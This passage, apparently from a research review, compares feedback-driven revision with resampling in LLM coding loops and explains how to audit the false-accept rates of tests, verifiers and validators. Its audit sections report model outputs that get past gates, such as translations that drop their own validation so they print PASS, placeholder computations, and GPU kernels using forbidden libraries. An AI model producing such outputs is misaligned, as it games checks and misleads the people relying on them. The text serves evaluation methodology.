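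Resampling also used the fewest output tokens at every model size, partly because it succeeded sooner and stopped. Verma reports that it used 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens, but that range fits only the comparison with reflection. Plain feedback used about twice as many output tokens as resampling at 1.5B and only about a tenth more at the larger sizes. These counts exclude prompts, which are longer when they contain a failed draft.

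### Anchoring

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it when it needs a different approach. To measure this, Verma compared the text of consecutive drafts. Under resampling, 2–14% of retries were nearly identical to the previous draft, compared with 33–68% when the model saw its failed draft.

Judging by the pass rates, most near-identical retries probably didn't fix the program, although changing one character sometimes can. Reflection cut the share of near-identical retries by about a third, and at 3B and 7B it was the best of the three arms with a visible draft.

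Longer prompts might also have distracted such small models, whatever the prompts contained. To check, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant change in accuracy, although the 1.5B model's score fell by 2.4 points. The check is only partial, because it measured single attempts and the main experiment measured eight retries.

Anchoring does less harm when first drafts are better. The larger models copied their failed drafts about as much as the smaller ones did, but a stronger model's failed draft tends to be closer to a correct program. Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, from a different developer, and with an uncompressed version of the 1.5B Qwen model (the main runs used compressed weights). Across all six configurations, resampling's lead over the bare notice shrank as first-draft accuracy rose, with a correlation of 0.96.

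Part of that trend occurs because a model with better first drafts has fewer failed tasks on which the arms can differ, which shrinks any gap between them. The last column below corrects for this by dividing resampling's lead by the share of first drafts that failed.

| Model | First drafts correct | Resampling's lead in points | Lead as a share of failed first drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17% |
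| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7% |

After the correction, the penalty is roughly constant for the four smaller models and falls only for the two largest, so the decline is real but is based on two models. The trend predicts that seeing a failed draft will stop harming stronger models, but it doesn't predict whether feedback will help them.

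### Evidence that the content of feedback matters

Other experiments did find that the content of feedback helps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites one of them, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026). İşcan tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, even smaller than most of Verma's, on 290 hard cases. Each case paired one task with one model, and eight earlier drafts had all failed the visible tests. Each arm then got four new drafts per case, and a case counted as solved only if one of them also passed a set of hidden tests.

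| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| The failed draft and up to six tests it failed | 26 |
| The failed tests without the draft | 15 |
| The failed draft and generic advice | 11 |
| The failed draft alone | 8 |

The generic advice was a placebo with the same layout and number of bullet points as the real feedback but nothing about the task. The model solved 15 more cases with real feedback than with the placebo, so the content of the feedback mattered here, an effect Verma did not detect. But real feedback only brought the model level with resampling. In both experiments, showing the failed draft without test information hurt results, and adding that information did not significantly outperform resampling. The experiments differ in how much of the harm the information undid.

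İşcan's selection of cases also put resampling at a disadvantage, since eight independent drafts had already failed on every case, but resampling still tied. The advantage of real feedback over the placebo may not be stable, since the placebo solved two more cases than the feedback did in a separate sample of 60.

A breakdown of the 290 cases fits the anchoring explanation. In the 159 cases where the best earlier draft passed none of the visible tests, feedback solved eight fewer cases than resampling. In the 109 where it passed at least a third, feedback solved ten more. İşcan found this pattern only after the experiment, and in follow-up trials on such nearly correct drafts, the most promising kinds of feedback did no better than a placebo. İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (2026) then tested prompts built from error patterns learned from earlier failures. Judged by the visible tests alone,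 the model solved 10 of 40 hard cases with these prompts and 12 with a placebo.

Larger models gave more favourable results in hardware design. In SpecLoop, where a model revises the written specification of a circuit, Chang and colleagues compared full diagnostic feedback with a bare pass or fail, allowing up to two revisions in both arms. The score reflects how often another model could rebuild a working circuit from the specification. Across six models and two benchmarks, full diagnosis scored higher in eight of the twelve combinations and lower in three, with one tie. The average score was 78.5% for a single attempt, 80.6% with pass/fail feedback and 81.9% with full diagnosis, so most of the gain came without any diagnosis. The pass/fail arm corresponds to Verma's bare notice, and the experiment had no resampling arm.

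*SeqFeed* (2026) reports a larger effect for models that write circuit designs. With MiniMax M3, a baseline loop with simpler feedback solved 41.7% of tasks and made no progress after its first 30,000 tokens. Structured feedback about the circuit's behaviour over time raised the final score to 57.0%. After 10,000 tokens, however, the loop with structured feedback had solved only 6.1% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the baseline, so a test with a small token budget would have favoured the simpler loop.

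In Java, however, detailed feedback showed no clear advantage over a simple notice that the code was wrong. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, planted faults in 50 working Java programs and gave GPT-4o-mini one attempt to repair each. For faults that stopped the program compiling, the model repaired 92% when told only "The code is wrong. Please fix it." and 94% when given the compiler's error messages, a difference of one program. For faults in logic, it repaired 86% with the simple notice and 82% with test feedback. Both differences are within the range of chance. The model repaired the fewest faults of both kinds when given comments that a model wrote in the style of a human reviewer.

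These repairs may have been too easy to show how much feedback helps. Nearly all the compiler faults were syntax errors, which are often visible in the code itself, and GPT-4o-mini had inserted the faults it later repaired. Java's test tool also reported little more than that the code had failed. In the same researchers' Python experiments, which used more informative test reports, test feedback beat the simple notice by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

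Anchoring on a program with one planted fault is the right strategy because one edit can fix it, but a model's own failed draft may rest on a wrong idea that no small edit can fix.

### Larger and newer models

Arimbur compared revision with resampling on HumanEval for four of the models in the Python study described earlier, allowing each method five drafts per problem.

| Model | Solved with revision | Solved with resampling |
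|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Resampling did better than revision with the smallest model, and revision did better or tied with the others. This fits the idea that stronger models make better use of feedback, but the differences are only four to six problems out of 164. Revision also ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so the comparison mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of randomness.

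Different stopping rules skew Arimbur's other conclusion, that revision uses fewer tokens than resampling. Revision stopped at the first success, while resampling drew five drafts for every problem and used up to 2.2 times as many tokens. A resampling loop that also stopped at the first success would have used far fewer, because the first draft already solves most of these problems.

Who writes the feedback can matter more than whether there is any. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave open models of 1 to 120 billion parameters up to ten attempts at each problem. On competitive programming problems from Codeforces, the models gained 17.8 points when they could see their earlier attempts but received no comments, 23.8 with comments they wrote themselves, and 35.1 with comments from the best available other model.

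About half of the largest gain therefore required no comments. The figure of 35.1 is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers waited until they had seen the results to pick the commenting model that helped each model most. Still, it is consistent with an earlier finding by Olausson and colleagues that replacing GPT-4's explanations of its own errors with explanations from human programmers raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%.

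Revision does poorly when the feedback contains no information from outside the model. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested several methods of this kind on mathematics problems, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When token use was equal, none of 36 comparisons found them significantly better than sampling several answers and taking the most common one, and ten found them significantly worse. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that sampling independent answers worked better on a mathematics competition than having the model repeatedly reconsider its answer, including for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A compiler or test suite supplies outside information, so these results apply to loops that use one only when most of the feedback is the model's own opinion.

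*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (October 2026), the most recent equal-budget test, had four large open models propose patterns to explain the two games and used software to test each proposal. At about the same number of input and output tokens, full feedback beat independent proposals for Qwen3.5, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When models in the comparison arm saw their own earlier proposals but not the test results, feedback had a clear lead for only two of the four. Each score is an average of just three short runs.

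Results from small models do not establish whether feedback beats resampling for frontier models. The trend in Verma's data and Arimbur's comparison both suggest that revision becomes more competitive as models improve, and the October test shows that feedback can beat independent attempts with recent large models. However, none of these experiments compared feedback with resampling on code using the strongest models of late 2026. The large gains in the previous section for Opus 5.5 and other recent models do not answer the question either, because they were measured against first responses rather than additional independent attempts.

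### How to run the comparison

Anyone who runs a revision loop can find out whether the feedback helps or only the extra attempt for their own model and tasks. The test needs at least two arms, the existing loop and resampling. If the loop does worse than resampling, a third arm that tells the model only that its draft failed shows whether the failed draft or uninformative feedback is responsible. A reflection arm is worth adding only if the loop already asks for a written diagnosis.

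- **Start every arm from the same failed first drafts.** Tasks that the first draft solves reveal nothing about retries. Verma treated HumanEval+ as a secondary test because it left only 32 to 75 failed tasks per model.
- **Use the same temperature in every arm, and set it above zero.** At zero, Verma's models returned an identical program on every retry, which makes resampling pointless. Verma, İşcan, and Olausson and colleagues all used 0.8.
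- **Match tokens as well as attempts.** İşcan's prompts with code and feedback were more than three times as long as the resampling prompts. The chess and Go experiment shows one solution: it cut off each comparison arm at the proposal where total token use came closest to that of the feedback arm, before anyone had seen the scores.
- **Score the outputs with a reference check.** In İşcan's experiment, resampling passed the visible tests in 42 cases and code with feedback in 35, but each solved 26 once the hidden tests counted. A tester who relied on the visible tests would have declared resampling the winner, and more attempts of any kind give a weak gate more chances to approve a wrong program.
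- **Compare the arms task by task.** Only tasks that one arm solves and the other does not can separate them. İşcan's 26–26 tie concealed 40 such cases, 20 in each direction, so a loop that alternated between the two methods might have solved more than either.

A report of the test should give enough detail for someone else to repeat it. *Seq@K* (2026), which proposes a standard score for sequential attempts, requires reporting the type of feedback, the checker, how the prompt is built, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. Without these details, two scores for the same model on the same tasks may not be comparable.

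## Checking approved code independently: how often it is wrong

The false-accept rate is the share of approved outputs that are wrong. To measure it, a tester needs a reference check that differs from the gate. If a loop stops when a benchmark's tests pass and the tester scores the output on the same tests, the measured rate is always zero, however many of the programs are wrong. Arimbur's Python results have this limitation.

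Even a small overlap between a gate's tests and the reference check can make the gate look better than it is. In *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote extra test inputs for a gate without seeing the hidden inputs used as the reference check. Three of its inputs happened to match hidden ones. The gate approved 7.0% of wrong programs with those three inputs and 9.0% without them.

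Four audits from October and November 2026 compared a gate with a separate check. They cover translated scientific programs, repairs after software updates, GPU programs, and mathematical counterexamples.

### Translations of parallel programs

Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *More with Less*, audited loops that translate scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing parallel code. They tested 30 small programs with three open models and two translation systems, their own and an earlier one called LASSI. The gate approved a translation if it compiled, finished without an error code and printed no failure message. As a stricter check afterwards, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared the original program with the translation's output and used a written rubric to judge whether the translation had done the intended work.

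The gate approved 700 of the 999 outputs (70.1%). Of those 700, 117 failed the stricter check, a false-accept rate of 16.7% (11.7% of all outputs). The false-accept rate was 13.6% for the researchers' own system and 21.9% for LASSI.

Shen and colleagues sorted the 117 by escape mode, the way in which a wrong output got past the gate:

| Escape mode | Outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder instead of the real computation | 31 | The program only fills its output with zeros |
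| Numerical error | 28 | An image program produces colour values that are off by up to 255 |
| Missing validation | 25 | The program prints PASS, but the comparison with reference results is gone |
| Wrong parameter | 12 | A constant is fixed at 0.3 although the test sets it to 0.001 |
| Indexing, buffer or memory error | 9 | The program ignores the colour channels of an image |
| Random-number error | 4 | The program uses one seed per thread instead of one per element |
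| Main computation never ran | 2 | The reported running time is not a number |
| Other | 6 | |

The missing validations point to a flaw in the gate's design. Some of the original programs compare their results with reference values and print PASS or FAIL. The model translates this comparison too, and a translation that leaves it out can't print FAIL. The gate therefore relied on output from the code it was checking. A gate that ran its own comparison with the original program's results would stop translations from passing by leaving out the check.

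DeepSeek V4 Flash, the judge in the stricter check, was also one of the three translators. It showed no clear sign of favouring its own translations, since it rejected 61 of the 259 that the gate had approved, a higher share than it rejected from either of the other models. But Shen and colleagues report no comparison of its verdicts with human labels, so the true false-accept rate could be higher or lower than 16.7%.

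They also report that the stricter check passed nothing that the gate had rejected. This was almost inevitable, because the rubric counts any failure message or missing output as a failure. The audit therefore can't show how often the gate rejects correct translations.

### Repairs after a software update

An update to a programming language or database can change what existing code does without causing an error. After one Python update, for example, `sum()` returns a slightly more accurate total, which may no longer match totals stored in a ledger. Chen and colleagues built 73 repair tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite, and measured which checks would stop a wrong repair.

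In most of the study, a repair is a combination of code fragments from a fixed menu, so the researchers could run every possible repair and count exactly how many wrong ones a gate would approve. The gate ran each repair on typical inputs and checked the output against the task's requirements. The reference check did the same with hidden inputs, and also compared the results with what the old program produced on the old software.

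On 52 test tasks, the gate approved 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge-case input per task, written from the release note describing the change, cut this to 6.5%, and the gate still refused only 1.0% of correct repairs. The added inputs target the behaviour that changed, which typical inputs often don't trigger.

These miss rates are percentages of the wrong repairs, not of the approved ones, and they also depend on the menu of repairs. With a larger menu, the gate approved 27.8% of wrong repairs on typical inputs and 4.5% with the edge-case input added. The rates fell even though the gate had not changed, because most of the added wrong repairs already failed on typical inputs. Chen and colleagues then added wrong repairs that matched the old program's output on typical inputs. The original gate approved 99.0% of these, and adding the edge-case input reduced that to 16.8%.

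In another part of the study, four models chose the repairs and could revise once if the gate refused. Of the 1,580 repairs the gate approved with typical inputs, 240 (15.2%) were wrong. With the edge-case input, 46 of 1,445 approved repairs (3.2%) were wrong. The models saw the edge-case input before choosing a repair, so the drop reflects both better repairs and a better gate.

When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments, one edge-case input reduced wrong approvals less for the stronger model. Among wrong programs that ran cleanly on the typical input, the share approved fell from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. The GPT-5.6-luna figures are less certain because it wrote few wrong programs.

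### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Developers use models to write faster kernels, and a task may require the model to write the main computation itself instead of calling an existing library routine. A kernel that calls the routine anyway can return the right numbers but still fail the task's requirements.

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six validators, the programs that approve or reject this kind of code, with a stricter audit of 716 existing kernels. The audit tested whether the output was correct, whether the kernel did the required work itself and whether its reported running time was genuine. To detect forbidden library use, the audit replaced the results of suspect library routines with random noise. If the kernel's output changed, the kernel depended on those routines.

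Depending on the validator, 51.7% to 66.9% of accepted kernels failed the audit, not counting those that the audit could not decide. This pool includes 60 controls, which are kernels that call a library on purpose, and eight handwritten kernels. Li and colleagues also give figures without them:

| Pool | False-accept rates of the six validators |
|---|---|
| All seven sets, including controls | 51.7–66.9% |
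| The five natural sets | 49.7–63.8% |
| The two main sets of generated CUDA kernels | 56.1–70.8% |
| The same two main sets, estimated from human labels | 44.2–51.6% |

Including the controls changes which validator has the lowest false-accept rate. On the natural sets, CUDA-Agent is lowest at 49.7%, compared with 52.4% for MusaCoder. On the full pool, MusaCoder is lowest at 51.7%, and CUDA-Agent rises to 56.4%. MusaCoder scans for library calls, so it rejected all but one of the 56 controls that failed the audit.

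Few of these false accepts involve wrong results. On the two main sets, the audit found wrong output in 4.0–10.1% of accepted kernels and forbidden library use in 51.9–67.5%. The wrong-output rate is the relevant one for someone who only needs correct results. The library-use rate depends on a rule the researchers applied themselves, since the original prompts for these two sets did not ban library use outright.

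Human reviewers were more lenient than the audit because they allowed library calls that the task openly declared. In one handwritten kernel, library routines used 99.6% of the observed GPU time. The audit failed it, but both reviewers accepted it because its task description mentioned "unchanged GEMMs", meaning that the matrix multiplications could stay as they were. Among decided kernels, the audit passed only an estimated 63% of those the reviewers considered acceptable and caught an estimated 96% of those they considered faulty.

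### Mathematical counterexamples

The lowest rate comes from Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They gave models false mathematical statements, each made by removing one condition from a true theorem. The model had to write a short Python expression for an object that meets the remaining conditions but violates the conclusion. A separate model had already written each statement's verifier, a small program that checks the conditions and the conclusion one by one.

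One of the researchers, who has graduate-level training in the subject, independently judged 177 outputs. The researcher found that two of the 101 outputs the verifiers had accepted were not valid counterexamples, a false-accept rate of 2.0%, and that two of the 76 they had rejected were valid.

This task is much easier to check than most programming tasks because a counterexample is a single object that the verifier tests directly, while a program has to work on every permitted input, including those nobody tested. The verifier can still approve a wrong answer if it misstates or oversimplifies a condition. Zouak and colleagues traced none of the disputed cases to an incorrect verifier, but they had already filtered 18,262 candidate statements down to 4,707, partly by whether a working verifier was available.

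The sample is also small, so two errors in 101 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Only one person did the labelling, so it is unknown how often a second expert would have disagreed.

### Patches that pass a project's tests

Tests from real software projects have similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects, accepts a patch if it passes selected tests from the project. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 accepted patches from 30 leading coding agents, systems in which a model edits a project's code largely on its own.

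GPT-5 was used to strengthen the tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those that still passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In one task from the web framework Django, a patch had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that missed edge cases.

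On 53 of the 500 tasks, the stronger tests were themselves flawed because they required details of the official fix that a correct patch doesn't need. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the rejections on those tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of all the patches.

Less strict checks find fewer errors. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests instead of only those in the modified test files, and found that 7.8% of accepted patches from three tools were wrong. On the 11,041 patches that Yu and colleagues used, an earlier set of additional tests called UTBoost rejected only 105, or 1.0%.

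### Verified programs with weak specifications

A proof checker can approve a wrong program if the specification demands too little, as with the ladder program that always returns 0. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested programs from a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, code and proof in Dafny, and software then translates the verified code into Rust. On one set of tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on a harder set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but faults in the translation or the tests could also explain some failures. The study did not separate these causes.

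A program can also be correct despite a weak specification. On the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them passed a further group of checks. One check turns the postcondition into a runnable test and feeds it wrong answers to see whether it rejects them. Hidden tests only test the program, so an audit of verified code also needs this check of the specification.

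Some programs pass verification without a specification of their result. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system whose example prompt contains no postcondition. Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs on HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny did not have to prove anything general about their output. The published totals imply that at least 106 of the verified programs (6.5%) failed the standard HumanEval tests and at least 355 (21.8%) failed the larger HumanEval+ set.

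The problem also occurs in other languages and in code written by human experts. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that in a manual inspection of successful programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Silva and colleagues cite an earlier project, IronSpec, that examined six verified Dafny systems and found ten specification faults, each of which allowed an incorrect program to verify.

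Clover, the consistency checker by Sun and colleagues, includes a test for weak specifications in which a model writes new code from the specification alone. If this code behaves differently from the original on a set of inputs, the specification may be incomplete, or the model may have made a mistake. Clover's full set of checks found six incorrect programs in an existing collection of human-written Dafny code.

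### Why the rates range so widely

The table gives rates over approved outputs, so the miss rates of 41.0% and 6.5% from the repair study do not appear in it.

| Study | Gate | Reference check | Approved outputs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zouak and colleagues | A verifier written for each statement | One human expert | 101 counterexamples | 2.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Typical inputs and one edge-case input | Hidden inputs | 1,445 repairs | 3.2% |
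| Vempaty and colleagues | Dafny verifier | Hidden tests | 1,080 and 1,545 programs | 11.5% and 14.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Typical inputs only | Hidden inputs | 1,580 repairs | 15.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Compiler, exit code and printed messages | A language model | 700 translations | 16.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Selected project tests | Strengthened tests | 11,041 patches | 19.8% |
| Li and colleagues, natural sets | Six validators | Output, library use and timing | 294 to 426 decided kernels per validator | 49.7–63.8% |

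Approved GPU kernels are wrong more often than the other approved code mostly because using a forbidden library counts as an error. If it did not count, the error rates on the two main sets of kernels would drop to about 4–10%, below those for the translations and the patches.

The strength of the reference check matters almost as much. The same 11,041 patches have a false-accept rate of 1.0% or 19.8%, depending on which additional tests the researchers ran. A low rate can therefore mean either that the gate is good or that the reference check is nearly as weak as the gate. An overly strict reference check raises the measured rate by counting correct outputs as wrong.

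Gates also differ in how much of the task they test. The counterexample verifiers test every condition of the task on the one object that matters, while the translation gate mostly tests whether a program runs. Finally, the false-accept rate depends on the drafts that reach the gate. Even a weak gate has a low rate if nearly all the drafts are correct, so a rate measured with one model or set of tasks may not hold for another.

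### How to audit a gate

The published rates are a rough guide, but anyone who relies on a loop should measure its false-accept rate on their own tasks. The procedure below combines the best features of these studies.

1. **Define a wrong output in writing.** The definition should cover any shortcuts that the task forbids as well as incorrect results. Record the type of each failure, so that readers can separate wrong results from broken rules.

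2. **Sample approved and refused outputs at random.** The approved ones give the false-accept rate, and the refused ones show how much correct work the gate throws away. If the true false-accept rate is near 15%, a sample of 200 approvals measures it to within about five percentage points. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 approvals without a single error. If the sample contains a larger share of some groups than the full set does, weight the results accordingly.

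3. **Label the outputs blind.** The people who label them should not know what the gate decided. Li and colleagues had two reviewers label 120 kernels separately and a third person settle disagreements, which occurred on 29 of them. A language model can screen a larger set, but people should check a sample of its verdicts, including outputs that it passed.

4. **Add edge-case inputs.** Write them from the task description, the specification or the release notes, without looking at the drafts. Where the task sets a limit, test values at the limit and just on either side of it. In the repair study, some wrong programs passed the edge-case input because their limit was slightly off, and a single input tests only one point.

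5. **Choose the source of those inputs carefully.** If a model writes them, use the strongest one available. The inputs that gpt-oss-20b wrote for itself let through 33.9% of its own wrong first repairs, compared with 8.3% for inputs from GPT-5.6-luna. Don't let the model discard inputs because it believes the old behaviour no longer applies. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the share of wrong repairs that the gate approved rose from 7.0% to 15.7%, because the model discarded many of the inputs that exposed the change.

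6. **Test the reference check on correct programs.** Run it on a trusted solution and, if possible, on a correct solution that works differently. A check that rejects the second one is probably testing details that the task does not require.

7. **Record undecidable cases separately.** Li and colleagues could not decide 147 of 716 kernels. Reviewers found defects in eight of the 19 undecided kernels in their sample, so counting them all as correct would hide errors, while leaving them out changes the denominator.

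8. **Use the escape modes to improve the gate, then audit it again.** The new audit needs fresh inputs if the old ones are now part of the gate.

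## Choosing the denominator for a false-accept rate

Three rates have the same numerator, the number of wrong outputs the gate approved, but different denominators, so a loop can look good on one rate and bad on another.

| Rate | Wrong approved outputs divided by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | All approved outputs | Can I trust an approval? |
| Miss rate | All wrong outputs the gate judged | How well does the gate catch errors? |
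| Per-task rate | All tasks | How often will a user receive wrong code? |

Suppose a gate reviews one draft for each of 100 tasks. It approves 63 of the 70 correct drafts and six of the 30 wrong ones. The false-accept rate is the share of the 69 approved drafts that are wrong, which is 6/69, or 8.7%. The miss rate divides the same six drafts by the 30 wrong ones, which gives 20%, and the per-task rate divides them by all 100 tasks, which gives 6%.

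A gate that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, so readers also need the false-rejection rate, which is 7/70 or 10% in this example. Similarly, a loop that approves nothing has a per-task rate of zero because it never delivers wrong code, so readers also need the approval rate, here 69%. The per-task rate is the approval rate multiplied by the false-accept rate.

Real gates differ widely in how they trade false accepts for false rejects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review equal numbers of correct and wrong changes to software projects. Seven models approved 77–95% of the wrong changes. The other three were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

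In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write checking programs for 222 tasks and found a more extreme case. On tasks that change the state of a simulated environment, the programs written by GPT-5.6-sol approved none of the solutions designed to trick them, but they also approved only 23.0% of the correct solutions.

Yin and colleagues divide the number of trick solutions the checking program approved by the number of all trick solutions, including those on which the program crashed or timed out. A crash can therefore lower the miss rate even though the program detected nothing. Anyone who calculates a miss rate has to decide whether to include such cases in the denominator, and has to report how many there were.

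### Other names for the same rates

Researchers use several names for these rates, and some names have more than one meaning. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard machine-learning terms. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so the false-accept rate is one minus precision. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is the miss rate.

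A false-positive rate can also use a different denominator. Shen and colleagues count the wrong translations their gate approved as false positives, but divide by all the outputs they checked, which gives a figure close to a per-task rate.

The term "false-accept rate" is ambiguous. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses it for the probability that a gate accepts an answer given that the answer is wrong, which is the miss rate. Biometrics has a similar convention. *False Match Rate (FMR)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines that rate as the proportion of impostor attempts that a system wrongly declares a match.

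In statistics, the false discovery rate is the share of accepted items that are wrong. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, apply the term to a system that either outputs a program or answers "I don't know". They divide the wrong programs by all the programs it outputs, which gives the false-accept rate. They pair it with "selection efficiency", the share of requests that get a program, which corresponds to the approval rate.

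*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) also uses the term "false discovery rate", but it counts a run that accepts nothing as having no errors. If a loop returns at most one output per run, averaging over runs then gives the per-task rate. The two definitions give very different rates when many runs end without approval. In the ASP study, DeepSeek V3's false discovery rate is 37.3% by Jeong and colleagues' definition and 24.9% by Hegazy and colleagues'.

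The numerator can also vary. Jeong and colleagues let a program count as correct if it passes a chosen share of automatically generated tests, so a lower threshold reduces all three rates.

### Why one gate can have many false-accept rates

A formula shows how strongly the quality of the drafts affects the false-accept rate. If *c* is the share of drafts that are correct, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, then:

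false-accept rate = *m*(1 − *c*) / [*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)*c*]

The numerator is the share of drafts that are wrong and approved, and the denominator is the share that are approved, whether right or wrong. In the 100-task example, the fraction is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63), or 8.7%.

The best checking programs in the main comparison by Yin and colleagues, written by GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones. Counting every wrong solution they did not reject as approved gives a miss rate of 5.4%. With those two figures fixed, the false-accept rate would change with the quality of the drafts as follows:

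| Share of drafts that are correct | False-accept rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 41.9% |

If researchers choose how many wrong solutions a benchmark includes, it can therefore measure the miss rate, but its false-accept rate is a poor guide to the rate in normal use. The same applies to the reviews in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, where half of the changes were wrong by design.

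Lu and colleagues separate the gate's contribution from the quality of the drafts using a measure called verifier gain, which is precision minus the share of answers that were correct before any checking. A gate that approves everything has a gain of zero.

Two gates are easiest to compare when both judge the same drafts. Li and colleagues ran their six GPU kernel validators on the same drafts and reported both rates, which rank the validators in the same order on the two main sets of kernels. In the ASP study, each model judged only its own programs, and the two rates rank the models very differently.

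### The ASP counts under three denominators

Ishay and Lee report how many outputs each model approved across all 1,000 problems and how many of those were wrong. They divide the number wrong by the number approved to get the false-accept rates below. The per-task and miss rates are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Approved | Wrong approvals | False-accept rate | Per-task rate | Miss rate if every unapproved run was a caught error |
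|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 989 | 50 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 50/61 = 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 982 | 86 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 86/104 = 83% |
| o4-mini | 958 | 119 | 12.4% | 11.9% | 119/161 = 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 938 | 130 | 13.9% | 13.0% | 130/192 = 68% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 667 | 249 | 37.3% | 24.9% | 249/582 = 43% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro approved an output for nearly every problem, so its false-accept rate and per-task rate are almost equal. A third of DeepSeek V3's runs produced no approved output, so its per-task rate is a third lower than its false-accept rate. V3's false-accept rate is 7.4 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its per-task rate is 5.0 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

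Someone who gave V3 all 1,000 problems would get 418 correct programs, 249 wrong ones and 333 runs with no approved program. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the counts would be 939, 50 and 11. These three counts are more informative than any single rate, and readers need them to calculate all three rates.

These rates cover a slightly different mix of problems from the average accuracy scores, which weight the seven task sets equally. Here, the three sets of 200 problems together make up 60% of the total.

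### How the weakest model comes to look like the strictest gate

The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the gate approves, so calculating it requires counting the wrong outputs the gate refused as well as those it approved. With approved outputs alone, the miss rate would be 100% for all five models, because the gate approved every wrong output in that set.

The last column of the table fills this gap by counting every run that ended without approval as a wrong output that the gate caught. For V3, this adds 333 caught errors to the 249 wrong approvals, for a total of 582 wrong outputs. This may overstate how many errors the gate caught, because some of those runs may have ended with a correct output.

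Under this assumption, the ranking reverses. V3 has the highest false-accept rate but misses the smallest share of wrong outputs, 43%, while the two Gemini models have the lowest false-accept rates but miss more than 80%. The ranking would still reverse if the assumption were somewhat off, because V3's miss rate would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% only if about 278 of V3's 333 unapproved runs had ended with a correct output.

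V3 looks strict because so many of its runs failed. It is credited with 333 refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro can be credited with only 11, because a model that writes or repairs nearly every program correctly leaves few wrong final outputs to refuse.

The miss rate is therefore a poor guide for choosing among these models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better choice for someone who relies on approved programs, because about one in 20 of its approvals is wrong, compared with more than one in three for V3.

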